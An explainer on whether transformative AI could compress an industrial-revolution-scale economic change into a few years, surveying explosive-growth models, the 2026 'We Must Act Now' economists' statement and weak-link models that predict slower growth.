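# Whether economic transformation in years rather than generations defeats human adaptation

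## What would it mean to compress an industrial revolution into a few years?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the eighteenth century, and the move from farms and workshops to factories and cities took several generations there and longer elsewhere. Some economists and AI researchers think AI could bring about a change of that size within a few years. One argument for catastrophic risk is that parliaments, regulators, courts and schools learn largely by trial and error, and such a fast change might leave them no time to correct their mistakes.

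### What "transformative" means

The term took its present meaning at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that sets off a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version with three alternatives, any one of which is enough:

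- AI systems can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives the transition.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, as these stood in 2016.
- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

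Before this, much of the debate about AI risk focused on superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect far better than human minds in virtually every field that matters. Karnofsky wanted a broader term for two reasons. First, AI that excels in only a few fields could deserve attention even if its benefits and dangers are unlike those of a superintelligence. One of his examples is a system that lacks many human abilities but speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. Second, he thought many different paths could lead to a transformation, so a forecast need not assume that anyone will reproduce most of what a human brain does.

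The broader term, "transformative AI", makes the argument about adaptation easier to state because it is defined by AI's effect on the world, which leaves open whether machines will outthink people in every respect. It has also caused some confusion about scale. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers use it for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, found that most people who read the foundation's definition thought it described a much smaller change than it did, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The transition that followed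 the first Industrial Revolution changed those measures far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did.

Karnofsky's definition does not specify how fast the change must happen. AI that transformed the economy over eighty years would meet it, and societies might adapt to that change much as they adapted to steam power. The claim that the change would be fast needs separate evidence.

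### The arithmetic of growth

The usual measure of speed is growth in gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, put this growth at an average of about 3% a year since 1900 and asked whether it could be ten times faster. His longer study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product above 30% a year. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that drives this growth to roughly 20–30% a year.

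Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tightened the definition of explosive growth to require that world output in a given year exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This rules out recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and output rose to 85 the next year, growth that year would be 42%, but the world would still be poorer than before the disaster.

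Small differences in annual growth rates compound into very large differences in output. Output that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years and grows tenfold in ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years, which gives the following figures.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 116 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 78 years | 1.3 |
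| 20% | 3.8 years | 12.6 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 13.8 |

At 2% annual growth, an ordinary rate for a rich country, output doubles about once in a working life. At 30%, it doubles in 2.6 years and grows tenfold in under nine. One year at 30% produces as much growth as about thirteen years at 2%. Over a government's five-year term, the economy would grow by about a tenth at 2% and to almost four times its size at 30%.

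These figures are a proxy for the number of new products, occupations, hazards and disputes that institutions have to cope with each year. A legislature would have less to do in an economy that produced ten times as much of the same goods than in one full of things nobody had seen before. In the past, though, growth in output has come with new kinds of output.

The world economy has never been seen to grow at 30% a year. The figure comes from growth models in which AI takes over most of the work that people do. Erdil and Besiroglu warned against high confidence in the prediction because it relies on using those models outside the conditions in which economists have seen them work.

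### The century from 1925 to 2025 in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) asks the reader to imagine all the discoveries, inventions and political ideas of the years 1925 to 2025 arriving in the single decade after 1925. In that decade, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and the first atomic bomb is tested about 200 days later. As the colonial empires dissolve, thirty countries become independent and write constitutions within one year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations. He believed that if the Americans had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

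The problem is what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up and other things do not. A tenfold speed-up of everything would be harmless. If people also thought, talked and held meetings ten times as fast, the 31 hours would contain as much deliberation as the thirteen days did, and events would turn out the same. Asymmetric acceleration has the same effect as keeping technology at its old pace and slowing everything else down. Human beings, their conversations and their learning are the hardest to speed up, and many institutions run on fixed schedules.

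So they offer a second version of the experiment. The century from 1925 to 2025 still takes a hundred years and brings the same technology, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of the normal waking day. People have a tenth of the time to understand the atomic bomb and the Cuban missile crisis.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some fields to accelerate more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would move fastest, because researchers in them can get far by reasoning and simulation. Drug development and high-energy physics would lag behind, because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. If so, a body that oversees software would come under strain well before one that approves medicines. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow that AI advisers might help a great deal with decisions, though they expect the speed of human thought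 and institutional schedules to remain a limit. They argue that fast progress would bring its own difficulties, for which people should prepare now, but they do not claim that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

The thought experiment is about technology and Davidson's threshold is about output, but the two describe similar speeds. Fitting a century of 3% annual growth into ten years would require growth of 34% a year, and fitting in a century of 2% growth would require 22%. The comparison holds only if output keeps pace with invention, and much of the disagreement is over whether it would.

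### The argument and the main reply

The case that such a transformation would defeat human adaptation has three premises:

1. AI transforms the economy and society within years.
2. Institutions do not speed up in step. Institutions here are the laws, agencies, courts, schools, firms and customs through which a society makes and enforces decisions.
3. Some of what goes wrong in the meantime is permanent, because nobody can undo it later.

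MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not once AI can do the work of human researchers. They argue that institutions usually learn by trial and error over roughly a human lifetime, which would be far too slow. They also expect hard-to-reverse decisions to come in rapid succession, for instance about new weapons of mass destruction or autocracies that use AI to entrench themselves. Other writers emphasize loss of control, where people can no longer correct or reverse the actions of AI systems or of the institutions that depend on them.

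The conclusion depends on all three. If the transformation takes generations, societies have about as long to adapt as they had with steam and electricity. If institutions accelerate along with technology, the faster pace is harmless. Permanence matters because slow institutions have always made mistakes and have often corrected them late. In a fast transformation, many people might lose their livelihoods, which would be serious, but if people could still repair the damage, it would not be the kind of catastrophe the argument predicts.

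The main reply is that technology spreads slowly, because firms have to reorganise, laws have to change and people have to form new habits before a working invention changes much. The delay between a technology working and people using it widely and productively is called diffusion lag, and it gives people time to notice and correct mistakes.

Economists long took a similar view of jobs. According to Business Standard's *Economists, tech leaders urge governments to prepare for AI job disruption*, the prevailing opinion was that labour markets would adjust gradually and workers would have time to retrain. Both sides agree that institutions are slow. Defenders of the reply expect that slowness to hold the technology back too, while those who fear the transformation think AI could do lasting damage without first being adopted by the slow parts of society.

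The speed of change has to be compared with how quickly people can correct the problems it causes. The response lag is the time between a problem appearing and a remedy working, and it has three parts. Detection lasts until someone with the power to act knows the problem exists. Decision lasts until they settle on a remedy. Implementation lasts until the remedy works in practice.

A fixed timetable can lengthen any of these, even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19. Everyone already knew about the problem and a remedy existed, but a key meeting on the vaccine's emergency authorisation in the United States took place almost a month after the company announced the results of its final trial. One possible reason is that the Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

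As a hypothetical but realistic example, suppose a problem takes two years to detect, three to legislate on and one to fix. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, output will be about 13% larger by the time the problem is fixed than when it appeared. At 30% a year, output will be nearly five times as large, and the law may well regulate firms and products that no longer exist. Such a lag is tolerable unless the damage becomes permanent before the remedy works.

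### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, worry about the speed of the change reached mainstream economics. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". More than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, were the first to sign it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

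The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could drive an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The risks they name include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards. They conclude that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must immediately start studying the economics of such AI and setting up incentives, safeguards and institutions that steer it towards complementing people and benefiting society.

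The signatories are unusually varied. Axios lists Paul Krugman from the political left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right, and people who have made policy, such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, as The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* reported, as did Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who had long played down the threat to jobs.

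In the Stanford announcement, Korinek said that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt, but that "AI may give us only a few years". He added that people cannot improvise their institutions in the middle of the transformation. Buie-Moltz (2026) noted in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* that Korinek is on leave from his university and heads the work on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic. He is an informed economist, but his employer builds and sells the technology whose speed is in dispute. His remark is a forecast, and the announcement gives no estimate to support it.

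The signatories call for preparation and do not assert that adaptation will fail. Every sentence of the statement except the last uses "may" or "could", and a call to build institutions makes sense only if there is still time to build them. The signatories also do not mention permanent damage. The one risk they name, job displacement, can be terrible for the people it hits, but governments can still address it afterwards. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, described the statement as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. Cunningham, the source of that title, said in the Stanford announcement that it was extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what would happen next.

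Critics objected more to the call for action than to the forecast. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, quoted by Axios, granted that AI might have big effects but thought it absurd for policymakers to act before they had any idea what they were doing. He wrote that he was glad nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. The economics writer Noah Smith declined to sign. In Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he complained that the statement contained no policy he could assess and pointed out that US employment rates were about the same as before the release of ChatGPT. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this sort of objection by arguing that anyone who waits for certainty about a very fast change will get it too late to prepare. Their argument depends on evidence that the change will be fast, and a person can sign the statement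 without being convinced of that. Acemoglu helped revise the wording before signing, and according to The Next Web he still doubts that AI will move as quickly as its promoters claim.

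## Why do some growth models predict transformation within years?

Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital (machines, buildings, computers) is accumulable because an economy can build more of it by investing more of its output, but labour at present is not. The models that predict growth of 30% a year differ in that one assumption about labour, because in them AI is a kind of worker that investment can multiply.

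### Workers as an investment

Investment alone cannot sustain growth when the number of workers is fixed. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops to the same group of people. Output rises for a while, but eventually nobody is left to use the next laptop. Because of these diminishing returns, incomes keep rising only if technology improves. Now suppose a company sells an AI system that does any job a person can do, for less money. Investors can then buy both the laptop and its user. The extra output pays for more of these systems, which produce more output, and a shortage of workers no longer stops the process.

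Davidson argues that AI workers would restart a feedback loop that ran for most of history. More output meant more food and so more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. From about 1880, however, people in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output made the population richer instead of larger, and growth stopped accelerating. AI workers would take the place of the additional people that higher output once supported.

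This reading of history is open to dispute. The figures for ancient output are very uncertain, and most papers on very long-run growth explain the record by a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, with no steady acceleration before or after. In favor of the reading, Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The sample is small, though, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate. The forecast does not depend on ancient data, because many models that economists built to explain growth since 1900 also produce explosive growth once AI can stand in for workers.

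### Ideas and capital that feed each other

Erdil and Besiroglu set out two such models in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. The first has a very simple equation for output:

Y = A × K^β

Here Y is output, A is productivity (roughly, the level of technology) and K is the stock of capital, which now includes AI workers. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to capital. If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output. The usual defence of β = 1 is that one could build an exact copy of every factory, AI workers included, and the copies would produce as much as the originals. If production also needs something that nobody can copy, such as land, β is below 1.

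A second equation describes how technology improves:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

I is spending on research. The parameter φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra research a given increase in spending produces. In the long run, a 1% rise in research spending raises productivity by λ/φ per cent. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) puts this ratio at about 0.32 for the US economy, so returns to research diminish quite steeply.

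If output rises by 1% and the economy reinvests the same share as before, capital and research spending eventually rise by 1% too. The extra capital raises output by β%, where β is the exponent on capital, and the extra research raises it by 0.32%, a figure given by the ratio λ/φ. If the two add up to more than 1%, each round of reinvestment brings a larger increase than the one before. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition, that growth is faster than exponential when λ/φ + β exceeds 1. While people do the work, β is only about 0.3, so the sum is 0.62 and the effect of each round fades. If AI does the work and β is 1, the sum is 1.32. Some fixed inputs would lower β, but growth would still be faster than exponential as long as β exceeded 0.68.

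This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and output in the model becomes infinite on a particular date. That is impossible, but Davidson seems right that every growth model applies only within a range, and that this one could hold for several doublings before physical limits made it useless.

The model also leaves open how much time people would have to adapt, because its condition determines the shape of growth but not its speed. According to Davidson, the world economy met a similar condition before 1880, yet growth still took about five hundred years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The loop could run faster this time because new workers could be added faster. A child takes most of two decades to become a worker, while a copy of an AI system needs only a computer to run on.

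Erdil and Besiroglu also concede that institutions may explain more of economic growth than their model allows, as Daron Acemoglu and others have argued. If so, multiplying the workforce would raise growth by less than the model predicts.

### A growing stock of digital workers

Their second model leaves out technological progress altogether:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L is the number of workers, human and artificial, and A never changes. Each year the economy saves a fraction s of its output. It spends 70% of its savings on AI workers, which is the split that maximises growth, and the rest on ordinary capital. An AI worker costs c dollars to build. With figures for the US economy in 2019 (output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital), the long-run growth rate comes out as

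g ≈ 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

Growth therefore passes 30% if an AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the savings rate. At a savings rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, the threshold is about $15,000.

To estimate the actual cost, they take a best guess by Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, that much computing cost about $15,000, which happens to be right at the threshold. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 operations would make it $150,000. The formula gives these growth rates:

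| Cost of an AI worker | Growth per year if the economy saves 20% | Growth per year if it saves 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 26% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% |
| $5,000 | 65% | 130% |

*Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001), an earlier paper by the economist Robin Hanson, reached a similar result. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, firms first use expensive AI only where it has the greatest advantage over people and later use it for most jobs. Annual economic growth rises from 4.3% to about 40%, close to the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

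The second model's first year illustrates its speed. Twenty per cent of $20 trillion is $4 trillion, and 70% of that buys about 187 million AI workers at $15,000 each. The American workforce, which took centuries to reach 180 million, would double in a year.

That sum also shows the model's weakest point, which is that it ignores the effect of demand on the price of computing. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so chipmakers would have to produce nearly twice the existing world stock in one year, for one country, without raising their prices. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this omission.

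They also leave out robots. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the cost per worker would be $115,000 and growth at a 20% savings rate would be about 7%. They reply that robots should become much cheaper as factories make more of them. Computing should also become cheaper. Its price was halving roughly every two and a half years, so if capable AI takes ten to twenty years to arrive, computing could be ten to a hundred times cheaper by then.

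The figures in the table treat the cost of replacing worn-out equipment as negligible, although the hardware estimate assumes that chips run for three years. If 30% of all equipment needed replacing each year, every figure in the table would fall by 30 percentage points, and an economy that saved 20% and paid $15,000 per worker would not grow at all. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a savings rate of 40% would bring growth back to 30%, and that some East Asian countries have saved that much. This is a fair reply, but the result still depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows yet.

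Without new technology, these workers could only make more of the existing goods and services for the same number of human consumers. Erdil and Besiroglu think consumption could still rise a lot, since raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over. Such a boom would strain power grids and put many people out of work, but it would bring few unfamiliar products or hazards. The case that institutions would be overwhelmed is stronger if AI also speeds up research.

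### Investment takes time

In both models, savings turn into factories and data centres immediately. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu add a delay of a few years between saving and investment. A delay of about three years cuts growth to roughly 60% of its former rate, so an economy that would have grown by 30% a year grows by about 19%. They consider this effect small compared with the other uncertainties. It is enough to take a borderline case below the threshold for explosive growth, but at 19% a year output still doubles in four years.

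*GATE* (2025) is a more detailed model from Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil and Besiroglu worked when they wrote their paper. The first of its three modules turns spending on chips and research into "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for improvements in software. The second turns effective compute into automation. Larger training runs allow AI to perform a larger share of all tasks, and more computing power to run the systems means more digital workers on each task. The third calculates output and reinvests part of it in AI.

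As automation spreads in the simulations, labour gradually becomes something that investment can build up, as capital is. The economy approaches the laptop-and-user example, in which output grows in step with the accumulated stock. Epoch keeps productivity in the rest of the economy constant and does not let AI automate research there. The result resembles the digital-worker model more than the hyperbolic one, except that chips and AI software keep improving.

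The speed of this transformation depends on settings that users can change in an online simulator. One setting is the gap between the computing power at which automation begins to spread and the amount that automates everything. With a small gap, AI takes over a large share of tasks soon after the first ones, while with a large gap the transition can take many decades. Users can therefore work out with *GATE* what a belief about AI implies for growth, but a fast result is not evidence that the belief is true.

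Its treatment of investment delay is more realistic than a fixed lag. Enlarging the capital stock K by an amount I costs

I + a × I² / 2K

where a is measured in years and sets how hard it is to build quickly. If a were three years, adding 3% to the stock within a year would cost 4.5% more than the plain price of the equipment, and adding 30% would cost 45% more. A rush to build thus becomes steadily more expensive, but never impossible. A similar charge applies to computing hardware. These costs cover the construction of equipment, and they leave out the years a firm may need to reorganise its work around it.

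Other assumptions also raise predicted growth. A benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions and, in the basic version, knows in advance how much computing power each stage of automation will need. Real investors do not know this, and they also underinvest in research because competitors share the benefits. Epoch warns that ignoring this underinvestment could by itself bias growth upwards substantially, and it offers optional settings that correct for both problems. Even when the planner is uncertain, the true path always ends in full automation. The model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and critics question this assumption most often.

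### The argument from research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar speed by considering only how much thinking goes into research, rather than modelling the whole economy. By their estimates of March 2025, the computing power available for running AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of systems of a given quality that the same hardware could run was growing about tenfold a year. Together these would increase AI research effort 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

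As long as AI does little of the world's research, its rapid growth hardly affects total research effort. That changes once AI contributes as much as people do, which they think is likely within two decades. The world has roughly ten million human researchers. A year after AI matches their contribution, there would be 10.4 million human researchers, and AI systems would be doing the work of 250 million.

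Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because ideas get harder to find and people who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with an equation much like the one for technology in Erdil and Besiroglu's first model. They conclude that to fit a century of progress into a decade, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or a little less than double every year. To be cautious about laboratories and equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold growth a year.

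Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing at parity and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining acceleration of its own progress. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade, which by their equation yields more than three hundred years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year. The argument's strength is its wide margin, since the growth of AI effort could slow to a tenth of its 2025 rate and still produce a century of progress in a decade.

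The estimate of 25-fold growth is less solid than it looks. It rests partly on the price of running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge, which fell about 500-fold in under three years. Nobody knows whether the price of original research falls at that rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that tests set tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real researchers have to choose their questions and may wait days for a result. The calculation also shows only how fast things could move if AI reached parity, not that it will.

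The other difficulty is that research requires experiments, which thinking cannot always replace. One reply is that overall progress is an average, so fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics, could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. That may be true arithmetically, but most of what shook governments between 1925 and 2025 was physical, such as bombs, aircraft, oil and contraceptive pills. A decade that produced a century's worth of theorems would be much easier to live through than one that produced a century's worth of physical change. A better reply is that if a shortage of experiments limited progress, AI systems could put the equivalent of millions of years of work into designing the most useful ones and analysing the data. This would get more out of each experiment, but a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take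 five years.

### Building things

Ideas alone do not transform an economy, so the pace of change depends heavily on how quickly factories, power stations and robots can be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" once robots are dexterous enough to build more robots and the factories that make them. Based on how long it takes to build factories and robots today, they think industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. They allow that growth may start slowly, because people would have to help build the first generation.

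Erdil and Besiroglu consider whether land and energy would limit growth. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use. Even if each unit of output kept needing as much land and energy as it does now, output could grow a hundredfold, which would take about eighteen years at 30% a year. Such limits would end a period of explosive growth but come too late to prevent it.

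Limits on the pace of construction are harder to dismiss. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so explosive growth of 30% would be only twice the best rate on record, with AI to help. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because China was catching up and could buy machines and follow methods that other countries had already developed. A frontier economy growing by 30% a year would have to invent its next generation of equipment while building the current one. Davidson adds that some individual businesses grow by 30% a year and populations of bacteria grow far faster. These examples show that such growth is physically possible, but a business growing that fast can hire people and buy parts from an economy growing more slowly.

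Davidson has a better answer to the objection that 30% growth is too far outside experience. He notes that the same reasoning would have ruled out growth of 0.3% before 1400 and 3% before 1900. The growth rate has therefore risen tenfold before, but never in only a few years. In the models Davidson studied, growth could also take a few decades to reach 30%, even after AI robots became able to do every job, because it takes time to build enough of them to add much to the human workforce. He believes the rise would take years rather than decades, but says that his reasons lie outside the report.

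These predictions depend on the assumption that machines can fully substitute for human labor. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output, and the models can predict much lower growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that partial automation could still produce a large one-off jump in output, but they consider this argument less robust than their other two. They also count regulation among the more serious obstacles to explosive growth, though they think it is unlikely to prevent it.

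### The stated probabilities

Some published probabilities of explosive growth are conditional on advanced AI and others are not, which makes them easy to misread. Davidson (2021) gave a 45% chance that by 2080 someone would develop a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a highly skilled person could do remotely. Given AI with that sort of effect, he put the chance of explosive growth at about 60%. Multiplying the two and adding a little for other causes gives his overall estimate of about 30% by 2100. In his summary he claims only that the probability is above 10%, and he says that on a different day he might have said anything from 15% to 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu cite his 30% as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, but his conditional estimate is about 60%.

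Their own estimate has the same problem. In their paper's introduction, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In the discussion, they call explosive growth "about as likely as not" (33% to 66% on their scale) if AI can do nearly everything. The two statements are compatible only if such AI is itself fairly likely. For example, if the chance of such AI is 80% and the chance of explosive growth given that AI is 60%, the overall chance is 48%. They argue only for the conditional estimate and refer readers elsewhere for the chance of developing such AI.

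These estimates are not independent of each other. Open Philanthropy employed Davidson and helped fund Erdil and Besiroglu's work, and Davidson commented on their draft. Christensen (2018) surveyed economists outside this circle about growth up to 2100. Their average forecast was about 2.1% a year per person, and none saw even a 10% chance that it would average more than 6%. Davidson regards this as the strongest evidence for the conventional view, but points out that Christensen reminded the economists only of twentieth-century growth and did not ask them about AI.

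All of these forecasts also run to 2100, so a transformation that began in the 2090s would still make them correct. In 2021 Davidson saw no sign of acceleration in economic data, and he took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within the next two decades. His 60% estimate allows for a one-in-four chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would prevent such growth, a question on which he wrote that he had done "very little research".

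## Why do other growth models predict decades?

Explosive growth becomes much less likely if some essential tasks still need people. Economists call such tasks weak links, because they hold back total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a growth model around weak links. In one of its two simulations, American growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075.

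### What free software would be worth

In their model, tasks are complements, so production needs all of them and more of one cannot fully make up for less of another. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the examples of the O-ring on the space shuttle Challenger and the ASML machines that chipmakers depend on. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below one, every input is essential, and even an infinite amount of one leaves output finite.

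The algebra is simplest when the elasticity is one half. Divide all tasks into two groups, and let X be the amount of work done in the first group and Z the amount in the second. Output Y then follows

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

where a and b measure how important each group is. In a competitive economy the first group's share of output, s, equals aY/X, and the second group's share, 1 − s, equals bY/Z. Now suppose AI makes the first group of tasks free and unlimited. X becomes infinite, a/X falls to zero, and the new level of output Y′ follows

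1/Y′ = b/Z = (1 − s)/Y

so output rises by the factor 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Tasks worth 30% of output would raise it by 43%.

For other elasticities (σ), Jones and Tonetti derive the factor (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), which gives the following levels of output relative to a pre-automation level of 1.

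| Elasticity of substitution | Software free (2% of output) | Tasks worth 30% free | Tasks worth 95% free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 2.9 | 8,000 |

The choice of elasticity makes little difference for software but a very large one once AI can do most things. At an elasticity of one, no task is essential, and making a single task free would raise output without limit.

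The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so people whose tasks machines now do for free don't move to other work. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, making tasks worth 30% of output free would raise output by 104% at an elasticity of one half, rather than 43%. Either way, the gain happens once, and growth speeds up permanently only if machines keep taking over more tasks.

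Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. The studies they cite on how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits because the studies also capture firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also point out that although a chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, the share of American business income that goes to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected when the elasticity is below one.

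The same example is a reason not to assume that slow growth is safe. Computers changed offices, armies and private life a great deal while growth stayed near 2%. Weak links limit the value of total output, but a society may still have to cope with many new things while output grows slowly. Jones thinks weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they delay its benefits.

### Seventy years of automation

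To set the speed of their simulations, Jones and Tonetti first measured how much automation had contributed to past growth. When a firm automates a task, the machine usually costs about as much as the worker did, so the firm gains almost nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve much faster than people do. Combine harvesters, for example, get better every decade, unlike people threshing by hand.

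Their calculation needs the share of tasks that machines had taken over at each date. They had no ready-made series for this, so they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them. They asked it to list, for each industry, tasks that were needed both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do, such as engine assembly in car manufacturing. They then had it assess, for one year in each decade, whether machines did each task, or what fraction of it.

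According to the answers, the automated share of tasks in American private business was a third in 1950, 55% in 1975 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did each year. From this, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain.

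They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how consistent the answers are. That seems necessary, because the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1 when they halve the automation rate. The historical finding therefore depends heavily on a language model's estimates of when machines took over each task.

### The slow simulation and the fast one

The model of the future adds research. Automation raises output, some of which pays for research, and the new ideas make further automation worthwhile. Jones and Tonetti assume that returns to research diminish about as steeply as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, so that assumption does not explain why Jones and Tonetti's model predicts a slower transformation.

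In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. Growth reaches 2.5% in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. Jones and Tonetti ran this simulation with three assumptions about the tasks hardest to automate. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by introspection. If machines can one day do everything, growth explodes. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth can stay slow for decades even if machines can eventually do every task, provided the hardest ones are automated late.

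In the second simulation, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they took over about 4% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth of 10% a year is below the threshold for explosive growth, but it doubles output in about seven years, which would already be very hard for legislatures to keep up with. The simulation starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the real American rate, so it describes an economy that is already growing faster than it used to.

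Both simulations depend on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly each round of ideas and automation feeds the next. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at

g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. Φ is about 2 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business. With population growth of 1%, even the slow simulation is therefore heading for growth of 19% a year, though it takes a very long time to get there. Private business is also close to the dividing line. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, Φ would pass 1 if machines took over 1.8% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7%, and it would be 1.3 if the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.3. Crossing the line by a little should hardly change the next few decades, but it does mean that the model gives no firm answer about what comes after them.

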